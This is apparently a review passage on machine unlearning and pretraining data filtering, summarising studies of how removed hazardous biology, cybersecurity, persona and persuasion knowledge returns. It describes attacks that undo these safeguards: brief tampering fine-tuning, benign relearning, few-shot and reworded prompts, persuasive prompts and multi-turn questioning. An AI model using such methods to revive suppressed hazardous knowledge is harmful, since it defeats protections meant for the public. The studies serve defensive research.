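Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on one eight-billion-parameter model, using a quiz on hazardous biology. They tried to restore the knowledge with prompts, by interfering with the model's internal activity, and by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was especially effective. No fine-tuning run used more than 16 steps or 128 examples, whereas an earlier version of the study, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, had allowed 50 steps. A single step raised quiz scores by more than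 25 points for six of the eight methods.

The table shows four of the methods. The original model scored 70% on the quiz and 0.78 on a written-answer test that reflects fluency. Representation rerouting pushes hidden states away from their original directions, and TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during unlearning. The recovery fractions are calculated from Che and colleagues' scores.

| Method | Quiz score after unlearning | Score after the most effective tampering | Recovery fraction | Written-answer score after unlearning |
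|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 25% | 67% | 93% | 0.13 |
| RMU | 26% | 57% | 70% | 0.68 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 19% | 0.12 |

TAR was the only method that kept the removed knowledge from returning during fine-tuning, but the resulting model could barely write. Gradient difference damaged the model's writing as much and did not prevent the return.

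Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, made image classifiers unlearn particular training images, which lowered accuracy on those images to about 50%. They then fine-tuned the classifiers on the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten images, and accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. A model never trained on the forgotten images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning, so the retain set could not have taught the classifiers about them. This is benign fine-tuning, which means further training on harmless data with no intention of restoring what was removed, and a developer might do it routinely. Language models are different enough that the size of the effect may not carry over.

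Unlearning can also be permanent, but often because it has damaged the model as a whole. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to apply 100 unlearning requests in a row to a six-billion-parameter model. With small updates, its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 9.1%, then returned to 80.0% after relearning. With updates six times as large, accuracy fell to zero and recovered only to 2.1%. By then, however, accuracy on the retain set was also near zero, so the model had also lost the knowledge it was meant to keep. Testing the model on the forget set right after unlearning would barely distinguish the two cases.

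### Shared topic and shared sentence form

These experiments established that removed knowledge returns, but did not show which data brings it back. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that the form of the sentences mattered more than whether they were on the same topic as the removed knowledge.

They used TOFU and chose as their target the questions that ask for an author's full name, for example by giving a birthplace and a date of birth. After unlearning, they fine-tuned the model on one of two sets. The topical set had other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and its answers even included their names. The other set asked for full names in the same form of words, but of different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they counted the smallest number of single-character edits d that turns one into the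 other:

similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence).

By this measure, the set with the same form averaged 0.45 against the target questions, and the topical set averaged 0.23. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the topical set restored none of the forgotten names, however long it ran, while a few updates on the set with the same form brought them back. The pattern also held for NPO and one other method.

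In an earlier benchmark, fine-tuning on data closer in topic to the removed knowledge restored more of it. Yoon, Hong and colleagues think this was partly because the datasets differed in size, and the larger ones gave the model more training steps. When they gave every dataset the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery during training, most of the advantage of closer topics disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter.

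A shared format might also explain some of the earlier findings. The TOFU material that Hu and colleagues used for relearning had the same question-and-answer style as the missing book titles. Deeb and Roger retrained and tested their models on multiple-choice questions in one format, so their result shows that the facts survived but doesn't separate the effect of format from that of subject. The retain set that Siddiqui and colleagues used was the same kind of data as the forgotten images. Topic probably still has some effect, since the public articles that revived hazardous biology were not written as quiz questions.

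The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning on sentences of the same form moves the weights in nearly the same direction as fine-tuning on the forgotten sentences would. If the forget set consists of one kind of question, unlearning can succeed by breaking the model's response to that kind of question, and any data that repairs the response also brings back the answers. The proposed remedy is to paraphrase the forget set into many forms before unlearning. Paraphrasing reduced relearning, sped up forgetting and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

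### Which weights move

Other researchers have looked for the cause in the weights. Siddiqui and colleagues found that classifiers whose weights had moved further from the original during unlearning were harder to restore, and they designed methods that move the weights further. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) object that random damage also moves the weights a long way, and they argue that which weights move matters more than how far they move.

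They estimate how much each weight matters to the forget set relative to the retain set (F), and the reverse (R), from the size of the weight and how active its input is on each kind of text. They then compare both patterns with D, the squared change that unlearning made to each weight:

score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D).

The cosine is 1 when two patterns match and 0 when they have nothing in common, so the score is high when unlearning changed the weights that the forgotten material used and left the rest alone. Across 30 unlearned models, this score had a rank correlation of −0.78 with the amount relearned, compared with −0.36 for distance, where −1 would be a perfect prediction. The correlation was still −0.74 after excluding models made with the paper's own unlearning method, which uses the same principle to choose which weights to prune.

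Unlearning might survive fine-tuning if it edits only weights that harmless text never uses. Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the data activates the weight's input, so training on harmless text will leave those edits in place. The protection weakens when the fine-tuning data includes the forgotten examples, because they activate the inputs to the edited weights again.

Their experiments on TOFU partly support this. They scored how much of the original answers a model could still reproduce, from 0 to 1. A one-billion-parameter model unlearned with RMU scored 0.11. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.41 with retain data alone, 0.42 with forgotten examples alone, and 0.74 with both. After unlearning with gradient ascent, the corresponding scores were 0.28, 0.15 and 0.40. Retain data alone therefore restored far less than the mixture, but often at least as much as the forgotten examples alone. A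 model never taught the answers stayed below 0.09 throughout. TOFU's retain set contains similarly worded questions about other authors, the kind of data that Yoon, Hong and colleagues found most effective.

Xiao and colleagues describe the same weakness in terms of directions in the model's internal activity. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation between texts, and many texts share them. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes these dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of the change along them. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k is roughly

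1 − exp(−c σₖ² T),

where σₖ² is the variance along that direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. If ten steps reverse 90% of the change in a dominant direction, they reverse only about 2% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

This suggests unlearning along the minor directions instead. On a cybersecurity quiz where the original model scored 57.6%, RMU lowered the score to 28.7%, and retraining on separate facts raised it to 54.6%, a recovery fraction of 90%. The best combination of methods lowered the score to 25.9% with almost no loss of general knowledge, and the same retraining recovered only 5.7 points, a recovery fraction of 18%. Targeting minor directions was only one part of that combination, and adding it to plain RMU made hardly any difference. Still, the combined result is much better than anything in the 2025 comparison, and it means that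 unlearning doesn't have to fail in the way the early experiments suggested.

The two accounts recommend different edits, to rarely shared weights or to minor directions, but both suggest that unlearning lasts longer when it changes parts of the model that later training data seldom uses. Sentence form fits this idea because a great many texts share it. The idea is discouraging for persuasion. A specialised fact about a virus may well depend on weights that everyday text doesn't use, but the ability to soothe an angry customer probably depends on the same weights as ordinary politeness, and approval training would use them constantly. Even for a well-defined subject, pruning can reduce general knowledge. In Chen and colleagues' cybersecurity test, the pruned model didn't relearn from retain data, but its score on a general knowledge test fell from 78.8% to 66.8%.

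A model might also resist relearning because it has become bad at learning anything, which would make it useless for approval training. In *Not All Change Is Damage*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) attribute this problem to the way many defences simulate relearning. Defences such as TAR suppress the knowledge that returns after a simulated update, but they check the model's other abilities only without that update, so a model that can hardly learn any more could still pass. Training the updated model to keep its earlier answers would not solve this, because it would also penalise useful learning. Their method applies the same update to an undefended copy and trains the defended model to be more like that copy. On average, this cut relearning by 30.4 points when the fine-tuning data was harmful and 9.9 points when it was benign, and the models became 3.5 points better at new tasks. A developer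 preparing a model for approval training would want to check both whether the removed knowledge returns and whether the model can still learn.

### Narratives, personas and threats

The work described so far concerns unlearning facts. A few researchers have tried to make models unlearn something closer to manipulation, but only some of them checked whether it came back.

Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, tried to remove two political narratives from four models of about 12 billion parameters. One narrative blames NATO expansion for Russia's war against Ukraine, and the other presents the United States as exploiting Taiwan and likely to abandon it. The forget sets were the models' own answers that gave these narratives credibility. They then asked the models about each narrative directly, as something commentators claim, and in comparison with a rival explanation.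 With the best stopping point for each model, answers endorsing the NATO narrative fell by 74%, 66% and 70% on the three kinds of question, although between 8% and 14% of all answers had become unusable. Answers endorsing the Taiwan narrative fell by 77%, 68% and 58%, with fewer unusable answers. These figures come from an automatic classifier that made a fair number of mistakes.

Suppression therefore spread beyond the wording in the forget set, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to remove a manipulative style of argument. But some traces of the narratives remained. When the questions replaced the countries' names with letters, the models very occasionally supplied the real names, slightly more often after unlearning than before. Makovska and Fletcher did not fine-tune the models after unlearning to see whether the narratives returned.

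Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Persona Unlearning*, tried to remove whole styles of answering, including sycophancy, from six models. They count a persona as unlearned if the model rarely adopts it even when the prompt tells it to. Existing methods had trouble meeting this standard. In one experiment on an impolite persona, NPO greatly reduced the model's ability to reproduce the rude answers in the test, but the model was still rude, and its score for forgetting the persona rose only from 5.3 to 8.5 out of 100. Gradient ascent and RMU scored above 70 in the same experiment, but only because nearly all their answers were gibberish and the score excluded answers the judge couldn't assess.

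Li, Shi and colleagues' own method starts from pairs of answers to the same question, one sycophantic and one honest. The average difference between the model's internal states for the two gives a direction for sycophancy. Training then reduces the model's activity along that direction and keeps the rest of its state close to its state for the honest answer. This raised the forgetting score for sycophancy from 3.6 to 100 on an eight-billion-parameter model, and to just under 80 on two others. When another model kept rewriting the prompt to bring out sycophancy, the score on the smallest model fell from 99.5 to 75.5, so some sycophancy could still be brought out. They also tested long conversations, but not further training, which matters most for a model that will go through approval training.

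Of the cases here, only the tendency to make threats was tested with fine-tuning. In a comment under the progress report by Sondej and colleagues, a member of the group described an early attempt to remove this tendency with a more selective unlearning method. The removal did less damage to general text prediction than a standard method, but fine-tuning designed to bring the threats back still succeeded, perhaps a little more slowly. The commenter presents this as a first result that needs more work. The result agrees with what Tang and Khanna found for deception. The group works on tendencies because it hopes to remove them before reinforcement learning can reward them.

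### Advice and reassurance as fine-tuning data

If shared form matters as much as it did for invented authors, approval training could be unusually effective at restoring manipulation. Much of its data consists of advice and reassurance, in which the assistant sympathises with someone's problem, explains it and says what will happen next. Manipulative replies usually take the same form. For example, "Your refund went through on Monday." and "Your refund was refused on Monday." have a similarity of 0.71 by the edit-counting measure, well above the 0.45 that was enough to bring back the authors' names. The measure compares only spelling, so a comforting lie can score as very similar to an unwelcome truth.

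A developer who had made a model unlearn manipulative reassurance might therefore revive it by training the model on honest reassurance about gardening or train times. Including such conversations in the retain set would not prevent this, since fine-tuning on retain data restored much of the forgotten material in both the classifiers and the TOFU models.

The effect may not be so strong for manipulation. The authors' names were single facts, each asked for in nearly the same way, whereas manipulation takes many forms. A forget set that covered those forms would already have the variety that paraphrasing is meant to add. Honest replies also teach the model to be honest, which may outweigh any accidental revival. Tang and Khanna saw little deception return after a hundred steps of training on honest answers to related questions. In all these relearning experiments, the model learned to predict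 text or labels that the researchers supplied. Approval training scores answers that the model writes itself, and nobody has tested whether shared form has the same effect there.

A developer could test this with a fairly small experiment before starting approval training. The developer would train one copy of the unlearned model on honest reassurance about unrelated subjects and another, for the same number of steps, on text about manipulation in a quite different form, such as encyclopedia entries. If the first copy then misled more customers than the second, the approval data would be a risk even with every dishonest answer removed, and the developer would need a forget set with more varied wording or a different removal method.

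## Filtering the training data, and how much training restores the knowledge

A developer can also filter the unwanted text out of the training data so that the model never learns from it. This requires training a new model, but it leaves much less knowledge for later training to revive. In two studies of biology and medicine, filtered models needed 1.5 to 13 times as much text to regain the missing knowledge as models unlearned with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's hidden states. The result depends on how much of the unwanted text the filter finds, and a persuasion filter would probably miss a lot.

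### Filtering biology by document

O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from 15,231 scientific papers on biology relevant to weapons. A language model listed technical terms from each paper, and the researchers dropped those that were too common in general biology, leaving 6,178. The strong version of the filter deleted every document that contained at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The weak version removed less from the last 50 billion tokens of training data, where a small classifier checked the documents that the word list had caught and put back those it classified as harmless. This reduced the share of documents removed from that part of the data from 9.36% to 4.96%.

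The word list was designed to delete too much rather than too little. On a labelled test set, it flagged 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even the most thorough filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology that were hard to guess from the options, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strongly filtered one 35%, where guessing would score 25%. In a harder version, where the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the score fell from 36% for the unfiltered model to 24% for the filtered one, about chance. The average score on four general tests fell only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

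O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the hazardous papers, for about 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models protected by circuit breaking, a form of representation rerouting applied after pretraining. When the researchers fine-tuned on the same amount of ordinary Wikipedia text instead, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change.

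Shared sentence form seems to matter a great deal for relearning, however, and Wikipedia articles look nothing like quiz questions. In another experiment, they trained two finished models on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice questions, after removing any that the word list caught. Both models became slightly better at quizzes. On hazardous biology, the weakly filtered model rose from 33.9% to 35.8% and the unfiltered one from 43.6% to 45.6%, so the gap between them stayed just under ten points. Practice in the right format did not bring back the filtered knowledge, presumably because the model had little of it.

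O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing the missing knowledge with false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then added the rewritten papers to the last part of training. This did little to slow relearning, and on several tests the models did better at hazardous biology than models trained on data that had only been filtered. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough about the subject from the false papers to guess well. A developer who tried to replace persuasion knowledge with false psychology could run into the same problem.

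### Filtering by token

Filtering whole documents is imprecise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from a model while keeping biology. According to their classifier, only about 23% of the web documents in their training data contained no medical tokens. In the documents that their document filter deleted, only half the tokens were medical. A document filter therefore lets many medical passages through and removes a lot of useful text.

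They trained a small classifier to label each token as medical or not, using the surrounding words on both sides. They then tried two ways of filtering. With loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. Its loss on a text is

L = −Σ mₜ log π(xₜ | earlier tokens),

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. With removal, the system also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Suppose a token filter for persuasion met the advertisement "Our lamps are made in Leeds. Only two left, so order today." Under loss masking the model would read the second sentence without learning to write it, and under removal it would see only a row of placeholders.

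Rathi and Radford measured the effect as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well.

For the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold for document filtering and over 7,000-fold for token removal. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. The larger figure must involve extrapolation, because the smallest model in the comparison, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/900 as much compute as the largest. This estimate follows from compute growing roughly with the square of model size when the training data is scaled to match.

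The models trained with token filtering scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss outside biology and medicine. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

When Rathi and Radford started filtering only after 40% of training, the slowdown was about ten times smaller than when they filtered from the start. A developer who filtered only the later data would therefore lose most of the effect.

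They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the one unlearned with RMU. The model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many.

### Why larger models need proportionally less text

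Larger filtered models needed less medical text, as a proportion of their pretraining text, to catch up with unfiltered models of the same size. This is partly because Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, roughly in proportion to their size. If a small model and one ten times larger both needed 50 million tokens of medical text to catch up, the larger model's share would be about a tenth of the small model's. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which lowers the share further. But a larger unfiltered model has also learned more medicine, so its filtered counterpart has more to catch up on.

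The share fell faster for RMU than for filtering, likely because most of the knowledge is still in an RMU model's weights. Fine-tuning an RMU model only has to undo the suppression, which may not take much more training as models get larger, while a filtered model has to learn the subject.

Filtering can therefore become more effective as models grow, even as relearning takes proportionally less training, because a large filtered model starts further behind and learns faster. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might instead become less effective at larger sizes, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

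### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Selective gradient masking (SGTM) is an alternative that keeps the unwanted text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of each layer for the subject they wanted to remove. Text labelled as being on that subject updated only the reserved weights. For some of the text labelled as harmless, the researchers switched off the reserved weights so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. All other text updated all the weights. At the end of training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

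This method tolerates missed labels because, once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the subject tends to update them more strongly than the rest of the network. Shilov and colleagues tested this by removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model's Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. If an ordinary filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

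They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, and compared SGTM with RMU and two data filters. The weak filter deleted articles on biology, and the strict filter also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model. This took 50 steps for RMU, 325 for the weak filter, and 350 for both SGTM and the strict filter. SGTM also reduced general performance by as much as training with about 5% less compute would.

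The table compares the two studies. For each method, it gives the amount of text on the missing subject needed to undo that method, divided by the amount needed to undo RMU in the same study.

| Method | Study | Subject | Text needed, relative to RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 3 |
| Token removal | Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 13 |
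| Weak article filter | Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 6.5 |
| Strict article filter | Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 7 |
| SGTM | Shilov and colleagues | Biology | 7 |

Deleting whole documents looks much better in the Wikipedia study than in the medical one. Wikipedia articles keep to one topic more than most web pages do, so deleting an article probably leaves less of the subject behind. The studies also used different settings for RMU and for fine-tuning. Model size does not explain the difference, because Rathi and Radford found that filtering's lead over RMU grows with size, and their medical study used the larger model.

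The Wikipedia model with the weak filter needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up, over 60% of the roughly 137 million in the biology articles. Such amounts depend partly on how hard the researchers try to restore the knowledge. Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate that restored it fastest in each model, and *DETER* follows them in tuning the learning rate. O'Brien and colleagues report results for one learning rate and acknowledge that other attacks might work better. A figure such as 300 million tokens is therefore best read as the amount of one kind of training that a model withstood.

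Measuring how much ability returns also requires a model trained the same way on unfiltered data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes work in which fine-tuning on viral genomes improved some hazardous abilities of Evo 2, a biological model whose developers had left such genomes out of its training data. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filtering, so we can't calculate what fraction of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

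### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering and SGTM don't help a developer who wants to keep an existing model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to make unlearning last. They first tested whether it is enough for a model to behave as if it had never learned the material. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model further until its outputs in both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, which showed that its weights still held knowledge of Korean that its outputs had not revealed.

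They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to match the same outputs. This is called distillation, and the new model is the student of the original model, the teacher. The student learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. A student that starts from random weights learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't acquire knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but doesn't appear in those outputs.

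In practice a developer has no perfect English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues used standard methods to make models unlearn Korean, then distilled each one into a new student model. The students relearned Korean much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Unlearning before distillation is therefore attractive for the many developers who already distil their models to make them cheaper to run.

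A cheaper version damages the unlearned model instead of starting again:

new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise.

Distillation then repairs the damage. A larger α makes the unlearning last longer but also makes the repair take more compute. The strength of the noise, β, matters less. At its strongest setting, this method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much compute. It required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

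The method worked less well on hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge in a two-billion-parameter model. It slowed relearning but lowered the model's general knowledge score by almost 5%, and some other methods struck a similar balance between the two. Lee and colleagues think they distilled too briefly, on text equal to 0.015% of the original training data.

Distillation would probably help less with persuasion. A teacher that has unlearned Korean writes no Korean for the student to copy, but one that has unlearned sales psychology still has to answer worried customers, and the student will learn any skill those answers show. In the arithmetic version of the experiment, distillation worked less well with a teacher that still solved 6.8% of the problems it was meant to have unlearned than with one that solved 1.3%. A persuasion teacher could easily retain more of what it was meant to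 unlearn than either of these did.

### Label noise

Every filter depends on labels, and label errors can undo much of its effect. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time. They made the classifier less accurate by flipping labels at random, then retrained models on the results. The first few extra errors sharply reduced the slowdown from filtering, and further errors had less effect.

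They found two partial remedies. A developer can lower the classifier's threshold so that it removes anything remotely suspicious. This deletes a lot of useful text, but a large enough model can learn the useful subjects from what is left, although somewhat less well. A developer can also train a token classifier on labels for whole sentences or documents. These classifiers filtered only slightly worse than those trained on labels for single tokens. This could matter for persuasion, where token-level labels would be expensive to produce.

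Rough labels worked well enough in the Wikipedia experiment. The weak filter left biology in articles about medicine and the environment, yet the filtered model was only as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with less than 5% of the compute. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models learn more from the examples a filter misses.

Anthropic's experiment on weapons knowledge shows how hard it can be to tell a good filter from a bad one in advance. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared several classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they tested the classifiers on harmful and harmless examples written by a language model. A large model given written instructions scored highest, at 0.96 out of 1, followed by a small fine-tuned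 model at 0.94.

The company used the small model to filter the pretraining data, because the large one was too expensive to run on everything. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of the trained model's advantage over chance. Scores on the other tests did not drop significantly. Adding the large model as a second check made the filter useless, and the weapons score rose slightly. Chen, Tucker and colleagues think the examples the language model wrote may have been too unlike real web pages. They did not fine-tune the filtered models to see whether the knowledge returned.

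### A leaky filter for persuasion

A word list would find textbook passages about persuasion but miss the same ideas expressed in everyday words. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) notes that keyword filters remove specific facts more easily than abstract concepts or viewpoints, which need trained classifiers.

Some classifiers for manipulative language already exist. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) used one model to detect propaganda and another to detect techniques such as loaded language, appeals to fear and name-calling. These might work on angry political posts, but they would be less likely to catch the quiet reassurance that the shop's support assistant might use, which contains no loaded language.

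A classifier could not label some sentences correctly from the text alone. "Only two left" is useful information if the shop has two lamps, but manipulation if it has two thousand. A better classifier would not solve this problem, because the text doesn't show how many lamps the shop has. The developer would have to remove both the honest and dishonest versions of such sentences or keep both. Medical text doesn't pose this problem, because a classifier can tell from the text that it is about medicine, whether or not it is true.

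The quantity of text makes the problem worse. Suppose that 5% of a 550-billion-token corpus teaches something about persuasion, counting the relevant parts of fiction, advertising, advice columns and arguments, and that a filter removes 90% of it. The model would still read 2.75 billion tokens of persuasion, nine times as much as O'Brien and colleagues used to try to restore biology knowledge. Even a filter that removed 98% would leave 550 million. A model may learn less from text scattered through pretraining than from the same text in concentrated training, but this is still a lot of text to learn from.

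A filter that catches 90% of the text would remove less than 90% of the knowledge. Rathi and Radford's models got better at predicting text on a subject quickly at first, then more and more slowly as compute grew, so the first tenth of the material probably teaches much more than a tenth of what there is to learn. Models can also learn from brief passages in documents about other things. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some French from phrases quoted in its English training documents. A model could similarly learn something about persuasion from a few good conversations in a novel about a con artist.

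Lowering the threshold would remove more text about persuasion, but it would also weaken the model in related areas. The strict Wikipedia filter reduced the model's performance in medicine, chemistry and the environment to the level an unfiltered model would reach with a third of the compute. For persuasion, the related areas include teaching, negotiation, consoling people and writing clearly, which are much of what customers want from an assistant.

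A filtered model might also lose the ability to make fine distinctions. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as an unfiltered model, but were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could train such a model to refuse medical questions, because it only had to recognise unfamiliar material. A support assistant cannot refuse every conversation that involves persuasion, so it has to tell an honest apology from a manipulative one, which is closer to telling neurology from infectious disease.

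A filter built from a good word list would probably work on textbook facts roughly as document filtering did on medicine. The model would explain loss aversion badly, and fine-tuning it later on unrelated text would not bring the explanation back. The same filter would probably remove very little persuasive skill, and whatever it did remove might return quickly, because almost any conversational training data contains more persuasion. Wikipedia was a fair example of harmless data for a model without hazardous biology, but any collection of customer service transcripts would contain some persuasion. In *Emergent Persuasion*, even fine-tuning on innocuous persuasive text raised an unfiltered model's score for unprompted persuasion on conspiracy topics from 23% to 59%.

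A developer could check this estimate on small models before training a full-sized one. Rathi and Radford did their label-noise experiments on models of up to 521 million parameters. The developer could train pairs of models at several small sizes, with one model in each pair trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data, and compare how well they predict sales calls and replies to complaints that neither has seen. For medicine, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew. If the gap for persuasion did not widen, the filter would probably be missing too much to justify a full training run.

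## Return through examples, conversation and retrieved documents

A model can still use knowledge that was kept out of its weights if that knowledge appears in its context, which includes the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents it has looked up. For example, a support assistant with the shop's complaints handbook in its prompt can follow the handbook's advice even if its training data left that advice out. Using the handbook this way doesn't change the model's weights, but later training the model on its answers would.

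Context can supply knowledge that a model never had, as the handbook does, or bring back knowledge that unlearning suppressed but left in the weights.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

*UnUnlearning* explains with an example why no removal method can prevent this. Suppose a developer makes a model forget the concept of a tiger completely. The model still knows what cats are, and it still knows what "big" and "striped" mean because it needs those words for zebras. A user can then explain that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would damage what it knows about zebras. If M is the original model and M̂ the unlearned one, the claim is that

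M̂(explanation + question) ≈ M(question).

A model that had never read about tigers could use the explanation just as well, so better unlearning would not help. The paper concludes that developers also have to filter what users send and what the model replies, and that these filters will probably be imperfect too. The argument is conceptual, and it depends on how much a short text can teach. One sentence can define a tiger, but reading a handbook may not make anyone good at calming people down.

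O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on their filtered biology models. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be ones that experts could already answer and that other people would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model took the test closed-book, with only the questions, and open-book, with the abstracts. Like the unfiltered model, the filtered models did well on the open-book version. Filtering had kept the facts out of their weights without affecting their ability to read those facts in an abstract.

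Adding circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of a chosen subject, made the filtered models less likely to answer correctly even when the abstract contained the answer. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every defence failed. One likely reason is that fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking, and the abstract then supplies the information the filter left out. In the researchers' other experiments, fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, so approval training might undo it too.

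The open-book questions were easy by design, so the test measured reading more than expertise. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that when harmful information is easy to find, a person could look it up without the model's help. That is less reassuring for persuasion, because the model would use the document to persuade a customer who has never seen it.

Blocking a model from using persuasion texts would also make it less helpful. The retired man with the suspicious email might paste in his bank's guide to fraud and ask whether the email matches the scams it describes. An assistant that could not use text about manipulation would be unable to help him.

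### Reviving suppressed knowledge

A few-shot prompt puts several other solved questions before the one the model must answer. These examples usually don't contain the answer, but they can show the model what kind of answer to give. O'Brien and colleagues put 16 biology questions and their answers in the prompt. The filtered models still did worse on hazardous biology than the unfiltered model, but better than models protected by circuit breaking. Filtering held up best when the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, which suggests that the examples partly taught it how to take multiple-choice tests. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted the few-shot prompts.

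For unlearned models, recovery depends heavily on the unlearning method. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tested models from eight unlearning methods on a hazardous-biology quiz, using five solved examples and various rewordings. Seven methods resisted these prompts, although four of them had also lowered the models' general abilities. For the eighth, erasure of language memory (ELM), one rewording that added no relevant information raised accuracy from about 30% to 57.3%. The original model scored 66.5%, so the recovery fraction was about 75%.

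The researchers also trained small classifiers to read the right answer from the models' hidden states. The same rewording let the classifiers find the answer in the ELM model, but they found nothing useful in the RMU model. RMU may still have left the knowledge in place. In the fine-tuning comparison by Che and colleagues, at most 16 steps restored 70% of what RMU had removed from a different model, so resistance to prompts is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

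In *The Limits of Obliviate*, Shah and Le (2025) tested whether persuasive prompts could recover knowledge that a model had unlearned. They had GPT-4 rewrite 300 prompts about Harry Potter as emotional appeals, logical arguments and appeals to authority, then gave them to four models that had unlearned the books. Correct information made up 14.8% of the answers to the original prompts, 24.5% of the answers to appeals to authority, and about 3% of the answers to emotional appeals. The authority versions also scored 9.3 times higher on a measure of how closely the characters and places in a prompt are connected in the books. GPT-4 may therefore have added clues about the books along with the appeals to authority, and those clues could account for the improvement.

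Ordinary conversation can have a similar effect. Pan and Wang (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, made two models unlearn hazardous biology and then questioned them over several turns. In one test, they asked the model to reconsider its answer. In another, they told it when it was wrong and blocked its first choice, which left three options. In a third, a simulated user first held a short conversation with the model, asking other questions and correcting its mistakes. The table shows the accuracy of four versions of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.

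| Version | First answer | After a request to reconsider | Second choice after a wrong answer | After a conversation about biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 67% | 66% | 49% | 74% |
| Gradient difference | 26% | 48% | 67% | 31% |
| NPO with a retain term | 25% | 53% | 61% | 30% |
| RMU | 27% | 27% | 37% | 25% |

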